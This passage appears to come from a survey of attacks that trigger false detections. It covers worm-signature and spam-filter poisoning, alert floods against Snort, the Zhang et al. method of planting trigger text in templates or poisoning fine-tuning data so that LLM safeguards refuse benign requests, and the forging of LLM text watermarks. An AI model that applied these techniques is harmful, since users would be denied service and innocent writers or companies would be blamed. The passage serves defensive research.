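The decoys cause the Bayes signature to produce false positives. In one test, they contained pieces of "Firefox/0.10.1", which appeared in 12.2% of a sample of ordinary web requests. The string contains six overlapping nine-character pieces, such as "Firefox/0" and "irefox/0.". Each piece can become a token with its own score, so an innocent request from that browser accumulates all six scores. The decoys also contained pieces of "shockwave-flash", which appeared in 11.9% of the requests.

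A signature based on the worm's fixed bytes would have matched 7 of 100,459 innocuous requests, or 0.007%. With ten worm copies and ten decoys in the suspicious pool, the resulting signature matched 11.74% of innocuous requests at the highest threshold that still caught every worm. Raising the threshold further made the signature miss every worm.

In further tests with other strings, Perdisci and colleagues counted an attack on the Bayes signature as successful if the signature matched more than 1% of innocuous requests. With one decoy per worm copy, the attack succeeded in all 45 runs with one pair of strings and in 18 of 20 runs with another. It defeated all three types of signature at once in only 44.4% of runs with the first pair and 20% with the second, so a defender often still had a usable signature of another type. With two decoys per copy, these figures rose to 62.2% and 85%.

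Counting each byte of a request towards only one token would remove the effect of overlapping pieces, though an attacker could still use several separate strings. A more thorough defence is to run the vulnerable program and watch whether the traffic takes control of it. This identifies decoys, because they do not exploit the program. Identifying decoys does not stop the correlated outlier attack, in which every item in the suspicious pool is a real worm. However, running the program can also show which bytes the exploit needs, so that the signature leaves out the planted ones.

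### Allergy attacks

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes allergy attacks, which make a signature generator block normal traffic and do not require a worm. Nelson and colleagues describe how such an attack works against Autograph, an earlier system that treats traffic from suspicious computers as possible worms. The attacker's computer first makes Autograph suspect it, for instance by scanning the network, and then sends requests similar to legitimate ones. Autograph builds a signature from those requests, and the network blocks similar requests from everyone.

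Testing new signatures on a collection of normal traffic before using them can miss some that block legitimate requests. Polygraph uses an old collection so that an attacker cannot slip a new worm's bytes into it. Such a collection contains no requests for a web page that went online last week, so the test would not stop a signature that blocks that page. A signature that blocks a rarely visited page may also stay within the limit on false positives.

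### Limits on learning a signature

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, prove that an attacker can force any system of this kind to make a minimum number of mistakes. They assume that:

- the correct signature is a conjunction of n tokens and stays the same;
- for each of these tokens, the attacker can create a set of r tokens, including the correct one, that the system cannot tell apart;
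- every training label is correct;
- the system learns the right answer after each item and can update its rule, which may take any form.

So there are rⁿ possible signatures. The table gives the minimum number of mistakes for different kinds of system, with an example for n = 3 and r = 10.

| System | Mistakes the attacker can force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not randomised, may make both errors | n log₂ r | About 10 |
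| Randomised, may make both errors | ½ n log₂ r on average | About 5 |
| May not cause false positives | n(r − 1) missed worms | 27 |
| May not miss worms | rⁿ − 1 false positives | 999 |

The last two rows differ so much because a worm reveals more about the signature than a benign item does. A system that must never miss a worm has to block anything that matches a signature it has not ruled out. The attacker can send a benign item with one token from each of the three sets, which matches exactly one of the 1,000 possible signatures. The system blocks the item, learns that it was benign, and rules out only that signature, so the attacker can do this 999 times.

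A system that must not cause false positives can block an item only if every remaining signature matches it. The attacker can send a worm that contains every token except one of the 27 wrong ones. The system misses this worm but rules out all signatures that include the absent token, so 27 misses are enough to find the right signature.

Tolerating even one missed worm greatly reduces the guaranteed damage. If the system must miss fewer than t worms, where t is below n, the attacker can force at least r^(n/(t+1)) − 1 false positives. With t = 2, this minimum is 9 in the example.

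These numbers don't directly measure harm to users, because the attacker chooses the items. Blocking 999 requests that no legitimate user would send may harm nobody. Venkataraman and colleagues also consider a system that only has to classify worms and regularly occurring traffic correctly. The bound then depends on d, the share of the signature's tokens that appear together in normal traffic. For a system that adds up token weights without randomising, the bound is log r / log(1/d), or about 3.3 mistakes with r = 10 and d = ½. Automatic signatures may therefore work for worms that look very different from normal traffic.

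The mistakes also eventually stop, because the signature is fixed and each mistake reveals more about it. A spammer can change the product, the wording and the sender, so spam has no comparable fixed part, and the proof gives no reason to expect a spam filter to stop making mistakes.

### Poisoning a spam filter with ordinary words

Nelson and colleagues tested false attacks on SpamBayes, a free spam filter that learns from its users' mail. They let the attacker write the text of some training messages but not choose the labels. The attack emails are spam, and the filter trains on them as spam, but they contain many words from ordinary email.

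SpamBayes first gives each word w the score

score(w) = N_H × S_w / (N_H × S_w + N_S × H_w).

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and S_w and H_w count how many of each contain w. A score near 0 suggests legitimate mail and a score near 1 suggests spam.

Suppose there are 100 messages of each kind, and "budget" appears in 2 spam messages and 18 legitimate ones. Its score is

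100 × 2 / (100 × 2 + 100 × 18) = 0.10.

The attacker now sends 20 spam messages containing "budget". There are 120 spam messages, 22 of which contain the word, so its score becomes

100 × 22 / (100 × 22 + 120 × 18) = 0.50.

The word no longer counts in a message's favour. SpamBayes moves each word's score towards a default value, and moves it further if it has rarely seen the word. It then combines the scores of the most informative words in a message into an overall score. By default, it passes messages that score up to 0.15 as legitimate, labels those above 0.9 as spam, and labels the rest "unsure".

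In this example, the attack emails make up 9% of the training data, but a much smaller share is enough to change the scores of rare words. Suppose an inbox has 5,000 messages of each kind and the attacker adds 100. The score of a word that appeared in 20 legitimate messages and no spam rises from 0 to 0.83. The score of a common word that appeared in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. Messages full of rare words, such as names and technical terms, are therefore especially exposed.

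### How much legitimate mail the attack blocks

In a dictionary attack, the attacker does not know what mail the victim receives, so the attack emails include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues trained the SpamBayes filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, plus 101 attack emails. Each attack email contained the 90,000 most common words from a collection of online discussions. The attack emails made up only about 1% of the training messages, but the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

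Barreno and colleagues later reported results for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% attack emails. The table shows the effect on legitimate mail.

| Words in the attack emails | Passed as legitimate | Marked unsure | Marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| An English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Common words from online discussions | 47% | 29% | 24% |
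| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The discussion list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. The last row is a theoretical maximum, since no real email could contain every possible word.

The 1% figure makes the attack seem less conspicuous than it is. In the larger inboxes, 204 attack emails with the discussion list contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages combined. A provider could easily notice emails that long, though Nelson and colleagues did not test a check for length.

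### Blocking one expected message

A focused attack targets a single message that the attacker expects the victim to receive. For example, a contractor might send the victim spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their employees, so that the filter blocks the rivals' bids. The attack emails can be much shorter than those in a dictionary attack.

Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 legitimate messages, using inboxes of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails. (The paper describes the attack emails as 16% of the original number, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its label for 60% of the targets. Guessed words gained much more in score than the other words lost, so the attacker did not need to know most of the message.

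### Rejecting harmful training messages

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new message before the filter learns from it. In the version that Barreno and colleagues describe, the defender trains one small filter on 100 messages and another on the same messages plus the new one, then compares the two filters on 100 other messages with known labels. The defender repeats this with different samples and rejects the new message if it does unusual harm compared with ordinary messages.

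RONI rejected every dictionary attack email in the tests. With RONI, the filter passed 95% of legitimate mail with or without an attack. Without an attack, RONI wrongly rejected about 3% of training messages and lowered the share of legitimate mail passed from 97% to 95%. It also raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some ordinary messages confuse the filter.

It was much less effective against focused attacks. The table shows how many of 35 targets the filter still passed as legitimate when attack emails made up 1% of the training data.

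| Share of the target's words guessed | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack emails, even when the attacker knew every word of the target message. It measures how much an email harms the filter's classification of messages the defender already has, while a focused attack targets a message that has not arrived yet. A company expecting bids could include old bids among its test messages, which might help if the new bids use similar words, but the experiments did not cover this.

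An unoptimised version of RONI also made training about 100 times slower. Barreno and colleagues warn that RONI could reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, especially if they resemble legitimate mail, which would delay the filter in learning to catch that spam.

Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" to the training data, since a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. The filter then never marked legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure" even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training data, so users would have had to sort most of their spam themselves.

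### An attack on antivirus software

False attacks of this kind have also affected real users. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began identifying a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013) report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

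The two Microsoft researchers traced the errors to hundreds of harmless files that someone had submitted the day before. The files contained fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other antivirus companies used to recognise malware, which caused Microsoft's automated system to create detections for clean programs. Because these files were harmless, unlike the attack emails in the SpamBayes experiments, the system was learning from wrong labels.

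Antivirus companies share samples with one another, so an attacker can reach several of them through this exchange. In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), Batchelder and Jia describe attackers exploiting it and say that Microsoft was receiving thousands of crafted files and suspicious reports every month. The 2026 work on "defamation" mentioned in the previous section studies the same threat in machine-learning malware detectors.

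## False attacks on detectors in use

A false attacker can also trigger a detector already in use, without changing its training data. Intrusion detectors have faced such attacks since about 2001. Researchers have since found ways to trigger both the safeguards that screen requests to language models and the detectors that look for watermarks in machine-written text.

### Packets written to match a signature

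A network intrusion detector compares each packet of data with a list of signatures. One rule in Snort, a popular free detector, flagged packets sent to a certain port with a certain twelve-byte sequence, because the remote-control program BackOrifice sent such packets. Anyone could read the rule and send a harmless packet that matched it.

Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, called this "squealing", because Snort's logo is a pig. They wrote a tool that imitated almost every signature in Snort's rule files, several hundred in all, and described five ways to exploit it:

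- hide a real attack among false alarms;
- forge the sender's address, so that one organisation seems to attack another;
- discredit the detector's records as evidence;
- teach an administrator to dismiss a certain alarm, then carry out the real attack that sets it off;
- distort the data from which an anomaly detector learns what is normal.

A program called Stick made the idea famous. *Fun with Packets* (Giovanni) describes it as an attack on the people who read alerts rather than on the network. Stick used Snort's own rules to generate matching packets with random sender addresses, and set off more than 450 alarms in two seconds. Organisations hire just enough staff for a normal number of alarms, so nobody would have time to find a real attack among thousands of false ones. According to Tedesco and Aickelin, in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, the FBI warned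 about Stick in March 2001, before the program was released.

### How a flood uses up inspections

Suppose a security team can inspect 200 alerts a day. The detector raises 1,000 a day and ranks 100 of them as high priority. Ten alerts come from real intrusions, and eight of those are high priority. The team inspects every high-priority alert and 100 of the rest at random, so it finds about 8.2 intrusions a day on average. An attacker then adds 900 false alerts.

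| Situation | High-priority alerts | Other alerts | Intrusions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 900 | 8.2 |
| 900 false alerts with low priority | 100 | 1,800 | 8.1 |
| 900 false alerts with high priority | 1,000 | 900 | 1.6 |

Ranking protects the team only if the attacker cannot produce false alerts that rank high. An attacker who copies public signatures can choose the ones defenders take most seriously and, at Stick's speed, produce 900 alerts in four seconds.

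*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. In the example, the flood of high-priority alerts raises this rate only from 80% to 89%, but the team now misses about four fifths of the intrusions it used to find. A team that monitored only this rate would underestimate the damage.

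Let B be the number of alerts the team can inspect, H the number of genuine high-priority alerts and F the number of false ones. Once H + F exceeds B, the chance that the team inspects a given high-priority alert is

B / (H + F).

To reduce this chance to p, the attacker needs F = B/p − H false alerts. For p = 20%, that is 900. If automation let the team inspect 2,000 alerts a day instead of 200, the attacker would need 9,900, which Stick could generate in 44 seconds. Extra capacity therefore helps little as long as false alerts take almost no effort to make.

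Many teams have too many alerts even without an attacker. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from an operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 27% came from attempts that compromised nothing, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical company receives over 17,000 alerts a week, about half of them false. As an example of this overload, *CORTEX* (2025) uses the breach of the US retailer Target, which failed to stop the intruders even though security products had raised alerts.

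### Defences against alert floods

Stick sent its packets without first opening a connection, which detectors could check for. Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which two computers open a connection by exchanging three messages before they send data. Patton and colleagues recommended that detectors keep track of connections, and Snort's developers added this in version 1.8. An outside attacker then has to find a computer on the monitored network that will take part in the exchange. As Tedesco and Aickelin point out, tracking connections does not help with attacks that need only a single packet, or with protocols that have no connections.

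They propose limiting the rate of alerts instead. In their test, the detector could report one alert of a given type per second, plus a reserve of ten for short bursts. On a recorded 80-second flood, the limit cut alerts from 300,299 to 109 and the log from 472 megabytes to 172 kilobytes.

This keeps the detector running, but it would probably discard the alert for a real attack of the same type that arrived during the flood. The recorded flood was also an easy case because it consisted of one type of attack, while Stick imitates many. If each of the roughly 1,600 signatures in the test had its own limit of one alert per second, an attacker who used them all could still produce about 1,600 alerts a second. A single limit for all signatures would prevent that, but it would also discard real alerts of every type. Tedesco and Aickelin suggest compressing and storing repeated alerts instead of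 dropping them, which preserves the evidence, but someone would still have to work out which alert was real.

Some newer tools rank alerts by how unusual the underlying events are. *Cutting the Fuse* argues that these rankings do badly against intruders who use a system's own legitimate commands. A false attacker can also manipulate the rankings. Giovanni noted that if an attacker repeats an unusual event often enough, a statistical profile starts to treat it as normal, so a real attack of that kind then gets a low priority.

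People become used to false alarms too. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) warned that crafted alerts could "desensitize security officers". The effect can outlast a flood of alerts, because security teams often respond to false alarms by adding exceptions that narrow the detection rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* contrasts this with ranking, which leaves the rule unchanged, and finds that the exceptions accumulate and persist. An attacker who wanted an exception might need only a few convincing false alarms a day, which would attract less attention than a flood. *CORTEX* describes an automated triage system that imitates analysts' past decisions and closes harmless-looking alerts by itself. Such a system could also learn to close the alarms that an attacker had taught the analysts to dismiss.

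### Making a language model refuse

Companies that offer language models also try to stop harmful requests. Some screen requests with a separate classifier, such as Llama Guard, and some rely on the model's training to refuse. Most research on these safeguards concerns jailbreaks, which get harmful requests through. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) studies how an attacker could get harmless requests blocked.

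The victim in their main scenario uses software that combines each question with a stored template before sending it to the model. The attacker adds a short text to the template, so that every request from this user contains it. Let u be a question, t the original template, t' the altered one, and f the safeguard, which returns 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". For every harmless question u, the attacker wants

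f(u with t) = 0 and f(u with t') = 1.

The attacker might change the template by exploiting a flaw in the user's software, tricking the user into downloading a malicious template, or taking over part of a system that passes text to the model. The attacker also needs a short text that triggers the safeguard but does not look harmful to a person, and uses an automated search to find it. In one version of the attack, the search uses the safeguard's parameters, which are public for Llama Guard, while in another the attacker can only send queries to the safeguard.

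Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each safeguard blocked for each position of the added text. Vicuna and the GPT models had no separate classifier in these tests.

| Safeguard | Attacker's knowledge | Text at the end | Text at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
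| Llama Guard | Parameters | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Parameters | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Parameters | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna | Parameters | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

When attackers had access to the parameters, the added texts at the end averaged only about 28 to 42 characters. Attackers could get short questions blocked more easily than long ones. Banning a list of toxic words from the added text made little difference to Llama Guard 3, which still blocked 97.6% of requests.

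The attack worked better against later versions of Llama Guard. Its average success rate across the study's seven settings rose from 75.5% for the first version to 93.2% for the third. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers neglect false positives. If the newer versions were stricter, the rise might also reflect the threshold trade-off described earlier, but the study did not examine this.

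With texts the search had found using Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 2 blocked 65.8% of requests, but GPT-4o blocked only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models that reason step by step are less affected by meaningless text. They did not test this explanation, and GPT-4o does not normally reason at length before it answers. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

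Zhang and colleagues also tried poisoning the data used to fine-tune the model. With 10 examples of harmless questions being refused, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless requests. With 20 examples and a hidden trigger phrase, it refused 77.8% of harmless requests containing the trigger. The figures for GPT-4o were 2.3% and 12.5%.

### Defences against induced refusals

Two existing defences against jailbreaks worked poorly here. One randomly alters each request before it reaches the safeguard, and the other adds protective text. Both lowered the attack's success rate, but the safeguards then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack.

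As a simpler remedy, Zhang and colleagues advise users who notice many refusals to check everything their software sends to the model, including the template. If they find the added text and delete it, requests go through as before. The attack is therefore most dangerous when nobody reads the full request, as in an automated system.

An attacker who can edit files on someone's computer could often do worse than cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues reply that refusals attract less suspicion than a program that stops working. The attacker would also need less access if the model reads web pages or messages from strangers. For example, someone could put the triggering text on their own page to stop the model from summarising it, although the experiments did not test this.

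### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually has several plausible candidates for each. A watermark is a hidden pattern in these choices that identifies the text as the model's. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely studied type. At each step, a secret key and the previous few tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model favours the green ones.

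In a typical setting, a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the model multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If the chance of choosing a green token would have been 25%, it becomes 71%. When only one token fits, the watermark has almost no effect.

The detector, which also has the key, counts the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, a text of T tokens without a watermark contains about γT of them. The detector calculates

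z = (number of green tokens − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

and reports a watermark if z is above 4. With γ = 0.25 and T = 200, ordinary text has about 50 green tokens, and the detector reports a watermark from 75 upwards. A text with 100 green tokens has z = 8.2.

Removing a watermark is a kind of evasion. An attacker who wants the detector to attribute a text to a model that did not write it can alter a watermarked text or forge the watermark in a new one.

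### Altering a watermarked text

Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, describe a "piggyback" attack that needs only one request to the model. The attacker asks for a text, changes a few words so that it becomes false or offensive, and presents the result as the model's work.

Suppose 100 of the text's 200 tokens are green, and the division into green and red depends only on the previous token. Replacing five tokens can then change at most ten colours, because each replacement affects only the new token and the one after it. At least 90 tokens stay green, so z is at least 6.5.

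In one of Pang and colleagues' examples, a short biography of Alan Turing was edited to give the wrong dates of birth and death and call him American, but z stayed at 5.98. In a larger test, they had GPT-4 make watermarked texts inaccurate by changing fewer than three words in a sentence. The detector still reported a watermark in 94.17% of the results. They checked 100 of the results by hand, and 92 were fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original.

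A watermark that survives more editing is harder to remove, but it also lets a piggyback attacker change more of the content while keeping the watermark detectable. Raising the detection threshold limits these changes but makes the watermark easier to remove.

A digital signature protects the forger's victim from this problem because any change to the text invalidates the signature. But this also means a single edit is enough to remove it, so Pang and colleagues suggest using signatures alongside robust watermarks.

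Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, try to build a watermark that distinguishes harmless edits from harmful ones. The meaning of the whole text determines which tokens are green. A trained model gives a paraphrase nearly the same green tokens as the original, but gives different ones when the meaning changes, which removes the watermark. They report strong resistance to paraphrasing, sentiment reversal and the insertion of toxic language. A wrong birth date changes the meaning of a biography much less than reversing its sentiment or inserting toxic language does, so it might leave the watermark intact.

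### Forging a watermark in a new text

To put a watermark on a new text, a forger without the key has to learn which tokens the watermark favours. The model's output can reveal enough to do this, as with the hidden classifiers discussed earlier.

An, Park and colleagues (*DITTO*, 2025) use distillation, which means training one model on another's output. They train a small model on about 10,000 watermarked texts, and it learns the preference for green tokens along with the texts' other patterns. They compare its predictions before and after training and average the differences over many contexts to isolate the part that comes from the watermark. The forger's model then adds this part to its own predictions.

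They tested the method on a red-green watermark and on SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, in which candidate tokens compete in small tournaments that depend on the key. The table shows how often the detector reported a watermark at a threshold meant to give 1% false positives. Where a cell has two figures, the paper gives both, apparently for the same test.

| Watermark and kind of text | Larger model: forged | Larger model: no watermark | Smaller model: forged | Smaller model: no watermark |
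|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green, creative writing | 93% / 76% | 14% | 86% | 11% |
| Red-green, book reports | 70% | 9% | 99% | 8% |
| SynthID, creative writing | 84% | 6% | 89% / 87% | 15% |
| SynthID, book reports | 13% | 9% | 6% | 7% |

The forger imitates the watermark of either the "larger" model, which has eight billion parameters, or the "smaller" one, which has three billion. The columns without a watermark show ordinary output from the forger's model.

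An and colleagues' method barely worked when forging SynthID watermarks on book reports, although they conclude that it has a "universal ability" to imitate watermarks. The detector also reported watermarks in 6% to 15% of ordinary texts, far more than the intended 1%, so practical use would require a stricter threshold. When the forger imitated a red-green watermark from a different model family, success on creative writing fell to between 43% and 55%.

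In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on watermarks by what the attacker can do. They tested two forging methods on four versions of the red-green watermark, with 100 texts each. De-Mark sends the watermarked model about 20,000 queries and can use the model's scores for candidate tokens. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of its forgeries. JSV learns from a ready-made collection of 30,000 texts, and the detector accepted at most 1% of its forgeries.

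Access to token scores may not explain all of this difference. An and colleagues tested a version of De-Mark that did not use the scores, and it succeeded in 82% to 96% of cases, compared with 10% to 42% for JSV. The much lower figures for JSV in *MarkSec* also suggest that its success depends heavily on the set-up.

Many of De-Mark's forgeries read badly. Only 47% to 64% of its texts both fooled the detector and got an adequate quality score from an automatic grader. An and colleagues measured quality by how predictable the text was to another language model. Repetitive text can score well on that measure, so their forgeries may have had similar problems.

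In *MarkSec*, the detector recognised only 56% to 80% of the genuine watermarked texts, a lower rate than for De-Mark's forgeries. A forger can favour green tokens more strongly than a company that has to keep its customers happy with the writing, so a high z-score is poor evidence that a watermark is genuine.

### Traces of forgery

Gloaguen and colleagues found that forged watermarks can sometimes be distinguished from genuine ones. A forger learns the colours of tokens in common word combinations but doesn't see rare combinations often enough to learn theirs, whereas the key works equally well for both.

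Suppose a genuine text and a forged one each have 200 tokens, 100 of them green. In each text, half the tokens are in common combinations and half in rare ones. The genuine text has about 50 green tokens in common combinations and 50 in rare ones. A forger who knows nothing about the rare combinations gets about 25 green tokens there by chance, so the other 75 must be in common ones. Both texts have a z-score of 8.2, but their green tokens are distributed differently.

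In practice, common combinations of tokens often leave only one plausible next token, so the watermark has little effect there. Genuine text can therefore also show a link between colour and frequency. To allow for this, Gloaguen and colleagues have the original model write a new text from the same first 25 tokens. They then compare the strength of the link in the two texts.

They tested the method on two kinds of forgery, one of them based on distillation, with a threshold that wrongly labels about 1% of genuine texts as forged. Given 500 tokens of text, it caught between 16% and 62% of forgeries, depending on the settings. Given 3,000 tokens, it caught at least 91%. An investigator can combine several texts from the same source to reach this length, but a single fake news item will often be too short.

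Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that a forger who learns adaptively might avoid leaving this trace. An and colleagues' method probably does leave it, since it gives more weight to word combinations common in its training data. But a piggyback attack would usually pass the test, because almost all of its tokens come from the real model.

### Whether a forged watermark is a false attack

Whether forging a watermark counts as a false attack depends on how people use the detector's output, because machine-written text is not necessarily malicious.

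Suppose a school punishes students for handing in machine-written essays, and someone adds a watermark to an honest student's essay. This is a false attack in the strict sense, because the essay is benign by the school's rules but the detector marks it as a violation. Forging a watermark that contains a customer's identity is also a false attack. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that a forger could use such watermarks to incriminate a particular user.

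The case is different if someone writes fake news and gives it the watermark of a well-known model. The text is harmful, and the detector is wrong only about who wrote it. This is a false attack if the task is to decide which company is responsible, because an innocent company gets the blame, but not if the task is to find harmful text. An earlier section describes a similar case, in which an intruder makes attacks appear to come from a legitimate computer.

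A piggyback attack fits the definition least well, because the detector correctly reports that most of the text came from the model. The error is to conclude that the model also wrote the words that make the text false or offensive.

### Who can repair the harm

The three kinds of attack require different access and do different kinds of damage.

| Attack | What the attacker must alter | Cost of a false alarm | Does human review help? |
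|---|---|---|---|
| Alert flooding | Only the attacker's own traffic | A little time for each, but missed intrusions overall | Review is what the attack uses up |
| Induced refusals | The victim's requests, or the model's training data | A request that goes unanswered | Yes, if someone checks the full request |
| Forged watermark | Usually only the forger's own text | Damage to the reputation of a company or writer | Only with the key or other records |

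An attacker's access determines whom they can target. Anyone who can send packets to a network can flood its detector, and anyone who can publish a text can try to blame a company for it. Blocking a particular person's requests requires access to that person's software or to the model, and adding a watermark to a student's essay requires access to the essay or to a program that edits it.

Appeals work best for refusals, because the victim notices a refusal immediately and knows what the request should have said. In a hospital or a bank, though, even a short delay may be harmful. Security teams cannot handle a flood of alerts by reviewing each one more carefully, because that takes longer and leaves more of them unread. They can still clear an organisation whose address an attacker has forged, if someone investigates that particular alert.

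Nobody can check a watermark by reading the text. The company that holds the key can run Gloaguen and colleagues' test if it has enough text. If it also keeps records of what its model wrote, it could search them for the original text behind a suspected piggyback attack and see which words someone changed. But the company has an interest in the result, and Gloaguen and colleagues point out that the possibility of forgery could also be an excuse to avoid accountability. A student accused of using a model has neither the key nor the records needed to challenge the company's answer.
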